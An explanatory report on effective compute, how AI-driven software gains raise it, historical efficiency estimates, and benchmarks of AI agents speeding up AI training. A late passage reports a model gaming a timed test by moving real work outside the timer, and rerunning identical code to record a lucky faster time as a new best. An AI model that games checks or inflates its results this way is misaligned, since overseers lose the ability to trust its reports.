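# How far AI-driven gains in compute efficiency could change effective compute and the balance of power between AI developers

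## What effective compute is and how software raises it

Effective compute measures how much an artificial intelligence (AI) developer can do with its computer chips, given how much arithmetic the chips can perform and how efficient the software running on them is. A developer can raise it by adding chips or improving software. For most of the field's history, people did all of the software work, but AI systems now do part of it by writing faster code for the chips, proposing changes to training methods and running experiments. More efficient software might let a small developer match a rival with far more hardware, or it might extend the lead of the developer that already has the best AI and the most chips.

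### Compute and its uses

Researchers measure compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of billions or trillions of numerical parameters, and building or using one takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, or roughly 3 × 10^22 in a year, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. That capacity would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP a year if every chip ran at its full rated speed all the time, but actual output is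 lower because chips never do.

Training builds a model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters step by step to improve its outputs. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. *GATE* explains that training is a one-off expense, because a developer can copy the finished parameters as often as it likes, while every use of the model requires more inference compute.

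Developers also spend compute on experiments, which are trial runs, usually smaller than a full training run, that test whether an idea works before anyone commits a large budget to it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference. Final training runs, which produce the released models, take a small share of R&D compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts that share at about 10% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in 2024, and at 23% and 12% for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, models that were never released and other research. Because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs' share of the computation performed is probably somewhat higher than their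 share of spending.

### The definition

Models generally become more capable as training compute grows, and the relation is regular enough to plot as a curve, with compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Better software shifts the curve to the left, so reaching a given capability takes less compute. The factor by which the required compute falls is the compute multiplier. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, bases the concept of effective compute on this picture in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

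Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, gives an example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). Suppose a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and a $100 million run produces one that solves 60%. An innovation with a multiplier of 2 would cut the cost of training those models to $5 million and $50 million.

The same shift can be read vertically. A developer that keeps its budget where it was now lands at a higher point on the capability axis, and to reach that point with the old software it would have needed the multiplier times as much compute. Hence the definition:

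effective compute = hardware compute × compute multiplier

If a developer trains with 10^26 FLOP using methods three times as efficient as a reference method, its effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This figure is meaningless unless the reference method is also given.

So far the old and new curves have been parallel, which makes the multiplier a constant, but the multiplier can also change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) therefore defines it as a function. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new method needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the multiplier at that level. The paper compares the LSTM, an older design for language models, with the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. An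 improvement whose multiplier grows with the size of the training run is a scale-dependent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a method whose multiplier is 2× at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000× at 10^25.

When compute multipliers vary with scale, estimates of software progress depend on choices such as the performance target and the direction of comparison. In image recognition, changing the target can change the estimated speed of progress by a factor of ten, according to Ho (2024) in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, think that a low target tends to understate progress. As for direction, one can ask how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, or how much less compute 2024 methods would need to match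 a 2020 model. Ho notes that people often treat these as the same question. When gains grow with scale, the answer to the first is larger because it compares the methods at a higher level of performance.

The measured efficiency gain also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use "mixture of experts", a technique in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows exponentially relative to the LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with an ordinary Transformer is relevant to what a developer who already uses Transformers could gain.

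### Three places to save

AI can save compute in the code that drives the chips, in the methods and data that go into a model, and in the research that finds those methods.

Improving code and scheduling is the closest of these to ordinary engineering. A kernel is a small program that runs one heavy operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an AI chip, and a better kernel does the same operation in less time. Scheduling software assigns jobs to machines, and a better schedule leaves fewer machines idle. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-writing agent, has found savings of both kinds. These savings need not change the number of FLOP in a training run. Gundlach and colleagues observe that FlashAttention, a kernel for the operation Transformers use to relate words to one another, saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count.

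Definitions of the multiplier differ on whether to include gains from using the hardware more efficiently. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early and influential attempt to measure the multiplier, counted FLOP and so left out gains from better kernels and from keeping chips busier. Amodei includes such gains, which is more useful for judging what a developer can do with the chips it has. His convention works if "hardware compute" means what the chips could perform at full rated speed, and the multiplier covers everything software does to get more out of that capacity. Software could still get much more out of the chips, since Denain and Wu assume that they achieve only 15% to 35% of their rated speed during the main phase of training at MiniMax and Z.ai. Raising that figure from 25% to 35% would be worth a multiplier of 1.4, with no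 change to the model.

Better methods and data reduce the number of FLOP needed. A developer can change the model's architecture, the training recipe (such as how much the parameters change at each step) or the data, by filtering out junk or adding material from which the model learns more per word. Individual changes tend to bring small gains. When Gundlach and colleagues swapped single components in and out of a small Transformer, a newer way of encoding word order gave a gain of 1.44×, and a newer activation function, a simple mathematical step inside the network, gave 1.17×. Amodei, who works in the industry, similarly describes frequent gains of about 1.2×, occasional gains of 2× and, every once in a while, a gain of 10×.

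Multiplying such figures together overstates the total. In the same experiments, four changes that should have given a combined 3.55× gave 1.33× when made together. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Replacing one modern part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributes.

The remaining place to save compute is research itself. As noted above, OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, against $4.5 billion for the rest of its research and development. If AI systems caught bugs before a run started, stopped hopeless runs early or picked better ideas, a developer with that budget might reach the same methods while spending a ninth less on the exploratory part. That would free $500 million, enough to double its spending on final runs. The usual measurements would miss this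 saving, since Hernandez and Brown, like most who followed them, count only the compute of the final training run.

### What a saving buys

A developer can use the compute freed by efficiency gains to train a more capable model, run more copies of its existing models, or run more experiments. Amodei holds that the gains go entirely into smarter models, because a more intelligent system is worth so much that companies respond to cheaper training by spending more on it. This is a plausible description of training budgets, and it explains why efficiency gains have not led developers to buy fewer chips. But inference, which means running copies of a model, needs the same hardware and took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

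The uses are partly exchangeable. A model that runs for longer on a problem, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can perform like a model from a larger training run. In *GATE*, each tenfold cut in training compute takes ten to a hundred times more inference compute to offset, and this trade works for a few orders of magnitude at most. For AI systems that already match the best human professionals, Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that ten times the effective compute might allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and improved by as much as the step from the 1,000th-best engineer in a field to the 50th-best. The essay calls this speculative, and it is best taken as an illustration of how one gain can be split.

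Unlike other uses of the saving, experiments may lead to further savings. Better software also takes effect faster than better hardware. A better chip helps only the developer that buys it, and only once it arrives, whereas better software, as *GATE* stresses, raises the output of every chip already installed.

### Partial speedups

Headlines about AI-written code often report that some component now runs twice as fast, or ten times. The effect on the whole is usually much smaller, and a simple rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, gives its size. Take the original running time as 1. If a share p of that time becomes s times faster, the sped-up part now takes p/s, the untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the whole becomes faster by a factor of

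1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a hypothetical training run, one kernel accounts for 30% of the time and an AI system makes it twice as fast (p = 0.3, s = 2). The run then takes 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 of its original time, a speedup of about 1.18x. Doubling the kernel's speed again reduces the time to 0.775 of the original, a further speedup of only about 1.10x. Even if the kernel took no time, the other 70% would remain, which limits the total speedup to about 1.43x.

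The same rule applies to the developer's whole fleet of chips. If training of this kind occupies half of the fleet, the first improvement frees 7.5% of it, and the "2×" result makes the developer's work as a whole only about 1.08 times as efficient. On a fleet of a million chips, that still frees 75,000 chips, so such work can save a lot of money without raising effective compute much. Large multipliers have to come from changes that affect nearly all of the developer's computing, which favours methods and data over any single kernel.

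### Results that the old method could not reach

The measure's main weakness is that it measures every new result by the compute the old method would need to match it. Sometimes the old method could not have produced the result with any amount of compute, so the multiplier has no definite value. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this in their formal definition. Where a method's performance levels off, their function for the compute required is undefined beyond that point, or informally "infinite".

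An invented example shows how the number becomes unreliable before that point. Suppose the old method's error rate is 10% plus 100%/C, where C is compute in some convenient unit, and the new method's is 5% plus 100%/C.

| Target error | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 11% | 100 | 16.7 | 6 |
| 10.1% | 1,000 | 19.6 | 51 |
| 10% | no amount suffices | 20 | none |

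The new method needs almost the same amount of compute in the last two rows. The multiplier goes from 51 to undefined because the old method reaches its floor. Between those rows, the multiplier rises above 51 by an amount that depends only on how close to that floor the target is set.

Real cases resemble this. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose 2012 success set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, did something no earlier system had done, and Hernandez and Brown did not estimate how much compute its predecessors would have needed. They suspected that a first breakthrough of this sort is often worth more than all the measurable savings that follow it. OpenAI's summary of their work describes the resources required as falling from "totally infeasible" to "merely high". When the comparison yields only an astronomical number, they advise looking at the whole curve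 instead. The LSTM comparison avoids this problem partly because Gundlach and colleagues assumed the same floor for both designs, so the old one can always catch up in principle. But their largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and its behaviour at the scale of modern training runs is extrapolated.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also make the measure misleading. It can greatly reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which produces a large multiplier. But as Ho points out in a 2026 essay, a developer whose best model took 10^25 FLOP to train cannot distil a better model from it with another 10^25 FLOP. Because the gain extends only to capabilities the stronger model already has, a distilled model's multiplier is useful for estimating the compute needed to catch up with existing models but is very little help in estimating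 what it takes to surpass them.

That difference affects competition. If one developer has three times the hardware of another and both obtain the same 2× multiplier, the ratio of their effective compute stays at three to one. If only the larger developer has the multiplier, the ratio becomes six to one, and if only the smaller one has it, 1.5 to one. The effect of AI-driven efficiency on the balance of power therefore depends on how large the gains are and who gets them.

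## Historical measurements of efficiency gains

People did nearly all of the research behind AI software until about 2024, so measurements from those years give a baseline for judging what AI adds. Most studies find that the compute multiplier grew several-fold a year, but researchers disagree about the rate and about whether the gains came from new methods, better data or bigger budgets.

Hernandez and Brown reported in 2020 that the compute needed to train models for much-studied tasks was falling exponentially, at a faster rate than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They said they would count a doubling of efficiency every five years, or about 15% a year, as a slowdown.

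The standard figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others that covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli's summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. The rate for image recognition was nearly the same, with a halving every nine months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times a year, and puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about 5 times a year. If both are roughly right, software has contributed about as much to effective compute as the growth in hardware has.

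### Reading progress off released models

Researchers have mostly estimated the multiplier from lists of released models, using each model's training compute, capability score and release date. One method fixes a score, finds the least compute that reached it at each date, and measures how fast that minimum falls. Another infers the multiplier from the difference in capability between two models that used the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. In a 2026 essay on software progress, Epoch AI's Anson Ho converts that difference into a multiplier of 2 to 5 a year.

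Few models share a score, so each trend line is fitted to only a handful of points, and one unusual pair can badly distort it. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, per year. Ho sets such cases aside and uses the median line, but admits that they undermine trust in the method.

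The other method fits an equation to all the models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to build a capability score that lasts, because most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a year or two. They took 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed models and benchmarks on one scale, where a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. They then assumed that

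capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The variable k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama families, where the training recipe stays the same and only the compute varies. That estimate made it possible to calculate b for every model and measure how fast it rose among the leading ones. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The average values, k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

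Because k sits in the exponent, small differences in it matter a great deal:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Rise in b per year | Multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7 |

The bottom row is probably too low. Later models have both more compute and better software, so fitting one line through all of them attributes some of the gains from software to compute. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 row but found no good reason to drop it. Their range is 1 to 50 times a year when the statistical error in each family is included. This whole range comes from one dataset and one equation.

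### A range from 1.1 to 300

The estimates that Ho collected have error bars spanning gains of about 1.1 to 300 times a year, mainly because data is missing. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and no single benchmark stays useful for long. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate, which tracks the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score, has a median of 16 times a year. Scher's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, cites published estimates of 3 to 60 times a year.

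More data would not fix every problem. The 2024 paper treated software quality as a function of time alone, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption is false and can bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also own the most chips, the equation attributes part of the methods' effect to the chips and understates software progress. If smaller developers have better methods because they have to economise, it overstates software progress. Whitfill's correction could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower than the paper's, and Ho, the paper's first author, accepts that this is potentially devastating.

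The estimates also miss much of post-training, the stage after the main training run in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems, because too few developers publish how much compute it takes. The omission could be large, since early reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so progress on benchmarks probably overstates progress on real work.

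Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is that compute efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. This is an informal judgement, and Ho says it might change from day to day. Over three years, the low end of the range would compound to an 8-fold gain and the high end to a 125,000-fold gain. Tadepalli, who pools four estimates and focuses mostly on the cost of running models, estimates growth of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Both reviews come from 2026 and draw on much of the same literature. They differ partly because they count different things, but the evidence is too weak to resolve the rest of the disagreement.

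### Experiments with old and new designs

Experiments can avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter knows the compute and controls the training recipe. The 2024 paper implied a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find its sources. When they swapped single components in small models, no component improved efficiency by more than 4 times, and all the components they tested gave a combined gain of less than 10 times. They also surveyed published results for innovations they had not tested, which added less than another factor of 10. They could therefore explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, compared with the implied 22,000.

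So the researchers tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained an LSTM, a modern Transformer, and a "retro" Transformer with four later improvements undone, each at a range of sizes from about 1.6 million to about 29 million parameters. All the models were trained on the same collection of web text. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, which is very little compute by the standards of the field.

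The Transformer's advantage in compute efficiency over the LSTM grew with training compute. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave it as 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The November 2026 revision has the figures given earlier, 7.9 and 29. The advantage grew because the Transformer's loss, its error in predicting the next piece of text, fell faster as compute increased. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model could remove, the researchers found that the rest fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. The compute an LSTM needs to match the Transformer's loss therefore grows as the 1.39th power of the Transformer's compute (0.093/0.067 ≈ 1.39), and the advantage grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies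 its advantage by about 2.4. This predicts a 3.7-fold rise from 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which matches the revised measurements.

The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's. The four later improvements moved the curve without changing its slope much, so they give about the same modest benefit at any size.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated another large gain that depends on scale, which came from changing how developers divide compute between model size and training data. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more. A 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan and others recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and others at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and data should grow about equally. The older rule wasted little compute at the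 scales where it had been tested, but the waste grew with the budget. At the scale of recent large training runs, correcting the rule was worth somewhat less than a factor of 10, a gain developers can get only once.

The 2025 version combined its results and extended the curves towards 10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale the researchers assign to leading models by 2024 or 2025. It estimated a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23-fold a year. The revision lowers this to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together make up 88% of the revised gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, where every factor of 10 counts the same.

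The "2 times a year" figure therefore reflects two big improvements rather than a new doubling found every year. The measured gain kept rising because leading developers increased their training compute about 4.2-fold a year, which moved them into the range where those improvements help most. Using the first version's figures, Tadepalli removes the scale-dependent part and is left with a gain of 2.6 times over eleven years, or about 9% a year. That is below the rate that Hernandez and Brown would have read as a slowdown.

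Software can matter even when budgets are not growing. A developer already training at 10^23 FLOP would get the full benefit of a better-scaling design as soon as it adopted one. But such designs have been rare, and small experiments can miss them, so scale dependence also matters to the argument about limited hardware.

### Five orders of magnitude beyond the data

The experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, and earlier for the LSTM, so the estimate for 10^23 FLOP requires extending the curves by a factor of 100,000 or more. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic. The relationship between scale and efficiency gains might change at larger scales, and no one has trained an LSTM anywhere near that scale to check.

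Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the slopes by widening and narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25%. When they held each curve to its measured value at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they also let the curves shift at the measured scales, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The second range is too wide, because it includes curves that contradict the experiments. The first range is equivalent to 1.75 to 2.6 times a year over eleven years, so the yearly rate varies much less than the total. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain in every case.

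The 25% margin is much larger than the statistical error, which is at most 0.001 on an exponent, against a gap of 0.026. Tuning is a larger concern. A design's measured slope depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. The field spent years finding good settings for large Transformers but not for large LSTMs, which it abandoned. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could improve the LSTM's curve and shrink the gap. As a precedent, they note that researchers long thought one standard training method was far worse than another for Transformers, until careful tuning nearly eliminated the difference.

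The experiments provide good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale over the range tested, but much weaker evidence of how large it is at the frontier. They also don't explain the roughly 6.5-fold difference between the revised figure of 3,360 times and the 2024 paper's figure of 22,000 times.

### Better data as the rival explanation

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could account for the fastest estimated gains. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's training recipe would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two models have real differences in design, but both are Transformers, and it is hard to see how those differences could produce a millionfold gain.

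Beren Millidge argues in the essay *most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading. Analysts use it for all progress that compute doesn't explain, which includes gains from better training data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now filter heavily, choose the mix of data carefully, and add synthetic data (text written by other models) aimed at the tasks they care about. Suppliers of training data earn large sums; Surge AI, for example, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

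Synthetic data and distillation can produce very large multipliers, partly because the usual accounts count only the small model's training compute and leave out the teacher's. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But distillation cannot explain all the measured gains. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main estimate of a 6-fold gain per year, and including them lowered it to about 5-fold.

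*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes a direct test using one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. Patel and Han trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

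Multiplied together, those gains would come to 44 times. But changing both at once gave only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The effects on scores may be mostly independent, but the compute savings evidently do not multiply, much as the savings from separate Transformer components did not.

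The test supports Millidge at small scale, but there are good reasons to expect a different balance in a leading developer's training runs. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits from a careful choice of text. A large model can learn from a great deal of mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave so little that the developer has to repeat it many times, which hurts performance. The result also depends on the benchmarks. One of the collections includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, and it did worse than a collection of ordinary web pages on tests of ordinary English. Some model improvements are designed to keep very large runs stable or to handle long texts, and they show little benefit in a run this small. Patel and Han argue that work on models was valuable mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable at all.

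Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They cite a claimed 10-fold gain from the literature for one carefully filtered dataset, but note that most common web datasets in that study came within a factor of 3 of one another. A gain of that size could explain most or all of the improvement that their accounting leaves unexplained.

Ho concludes that data and scale both matter, which is the most reasonable reading. Better data can explain why models kept improving through a year in which training compute grew little, while scale-dependent designs cannot easily do so. The balance between data and scale affects what AI systems might contribute. As the researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han, improving a data collection often consists of trying a filter, training a model and checking the score, which automated researchers could do in bulk. Finding a successor to the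 Transformer may not suit this kind of trial and error. Filtering also has a limit, because most of the collections in the test were selected from the same archive of web pages.

### The cost of running models

Analysts estimate gains in inference efficiency mainly from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

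Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and sellers compete. To isolate the effect of software, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Dividing out the fall in hardware prices left a gain of about 3 times a year. Tadepalli puts the figure at 3.2, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This is close to the familiar figure for training, though the two measure different things and may agree by chance.

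Some estimates are much larger. A 2025 Epoch AI analysis by Ben Cottier and others found that prices per token at a fixed quality may fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Part of the difference is that newer models, especially those that reason at length, use many more tokens per question, so the price per token falls faster than the price per answer. The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* found that the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores on the science test, but only 1.7 for the lowest. Distillation may explain some of the fast declines, because it lets small models match results that recently required large ones. In that case, part of the cost has moved into training the large model and does not appear in price lists.

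Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. On the science test, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run. A developer can therefore serve a model of last year's quality with perhaps a third of the compute and still need more chips, because its best model now runs for much longer on each question.

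### AI's share of the record

None of these studies isolates AI's contribution to the efficiency gains. They compare finished models, training recipes or prices, and a better data filter changes the result by the same amount whether a person or an AI system wrote it. This hardly matters for the years up to 2023, because AI did so little of the work. Estimates that extend into 2025 may already include some AI help, which can't be separated out with the available data.

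A speed-up in the trend would suggest that AI is contributing to software progress, and there may have been one. Ho and colleagues found a break in their capability scores around April 2024, when growth among leading models nearly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But their method also detected a break in 38% of simulated histories that had none, and their scores reflect extra compute as well as better software. The number of people working on compute efficiency was also rising quickly. Tadepalli cites estimates that staff grew by a factor of 2.3 a year at OpenAI and about 2.4 across AI laboratories. The extra researchers could have sped up software progress without any help from AI.

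## Controlled tests of AI agents that speed up AI training

Unlike lists of released models, controlled tests can isolate what AI contributes. The experimenter gives an agent (a model that writes code, runs it and acts on the results without human help) a starting program and a budget, then measures how much the agent improves the program. The results depend heavily on the starting program. Agents have made unoptimised training code dozens of times faster, but in a large test that began from a recipe experts had already tuned, the best agent cut the number of training steps by about a sixth.

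### Making slow code fast

Anthropic has given the same test to most of its models since Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Each model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make the training faster while the code still passes correctness tests. The score is the original training time divided by the fastest time the model achieves. Anthropic equates a 4× speedup with four to eight hours of skilled human work. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists a score of 51.91× for that model, compared with 34× for Claude Opus 4.6 and 16.53× for Claude Opus 4.5.

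In June 2026, Anthropic reported a flaw in the test in its system card for Claude Mythos 5. The training time depended on the machine's processor, which had varied from run to run. Anthropic fixed the processor and tested the models again, about 30 times each:

| Model | Speedup first published | Speedup in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.84× | 3.34× |
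| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5× | 6.55× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61× |

The June card lists Mythos Preview's score as 42.42×, although the April card had printed 51.91×. Either figure fits the upward trend, in which the speedup grew almost 18-fold from Opus 4 to Mythos 5 in about a year. Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, because it usually treated the result of one round of improvements as good enough and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so the average score depends on whether a model keeps going as well as on its skill.

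The test gives no reason to expect a 52-fold saving on a real training run, which would be worth about 1.7 years of software progress even at Ho's guess of a 10-fold gain per year. A program can become 52 times faster only if 98% of its original running time was avoidable, and no developer would knowingly spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run with code that wasteful.

Anthropic also tests models on writing kernels, where the scores are higher still. On the hard version of the task, the company equates a 4× speedup with one hour of skilled human work, 200× with eight hours and 300× with forty, so the last 32 hours add only a factor of 1.5. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached 252×. Among the 2026 models, Opus 4.6 reached 190×, Opus 4.7 372×, Mythos Preview 399× and Mythos 5 431×. These are each model's best results, not averages. They also depend on the scaffold, the software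 that supplies a model with tools and instructions. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427×, more than double its usual score and almost level with Mythos 5.

Claude Mythos 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but one of the tasks in Anthropic's set, so the company no longer relies on those tasks to judge whether AI can greatly accelerate its research. Anthropic did not run them for the later Mythos 5.1.

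Agents can also cheat on timed tests. In the training test, Mythos Preview noticed a function that ran outside the timed part of the program. It moved the real work there, so the timer measured only a simple lookup. Anthropic checks the transcripts for such tricks and excluded these attempts from the score. The same model also behaved questionably on another optimisation job. After it finished improving the code, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement. Its typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best.

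That false gain is only 1.4%, which is negligible next to a 52-fold speedup but at least as large as many genuine improvements to well-tuned code.

### Starting from a tuned recipe

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. That is a 31-fold speedup, but an average of less than 5% per record.

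Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes 153 runs by 18 models on a variant of this contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Most of the winning changes are to the optimizer, the rule that decides how far to adjust each parameter at each step. Every agent had eight Nvidia H200 chips and no internet access, and the longest runs lasted more than eight days. The agents started from a tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train the model eight times with random seeds it could not change, and the average result had to meet a threshold that luck alone would meet about once in a thousand attempts.

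These are some of the results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, with the saving worked out as the baseline's steps divided by the agent's:

| Recipe | Steps | Share of gap closed | Saving | Days | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,290 | 0% | 1.00× | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.02× | 1.1 | 185 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 1.08× | 6.1 | 963 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 1.13× | 2.9 | 292 |
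| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 1.21× | 8.7 | 811 |
| Human record | 2,600 | 100% | 1.27× | | |

Fable 5 cut the number of training steps from 3,290 to 2,726. This removed 564 of the 690 steps between the baseline and the human record, or 81.7% of the gap, but it is only 17% fewer steps than the baseline, an efficiency gain of about 1.21 times. The reduction in compute could differ, because the contest doesn't measure how much compute each step takes.

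Fable 5 is the general-release version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards, so essentially the same model achieved a 70-fold speedup on Anthropic's test and a 1.21-fold saving on the speedrun. The results differ mainly because the starting programs contained different amounts of waste. At least 98% of the running time in Anthropic's code was avoidable. The best human effort had removed only 21% of the steps in the speedrun recipe, so an agent that matched that record would have scored 1.27×.

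By METR's classification, ideas that contributors took directly from papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7 in the speedrun's 31-fold speedup, adaptations of existing ideas for a factor of 3.0, and new inventions for a factor of 1.6. One record gained 30% mostly by switching to a newly released library. A model that has read the literature can quickly catch up with existing work in this way, but only once.

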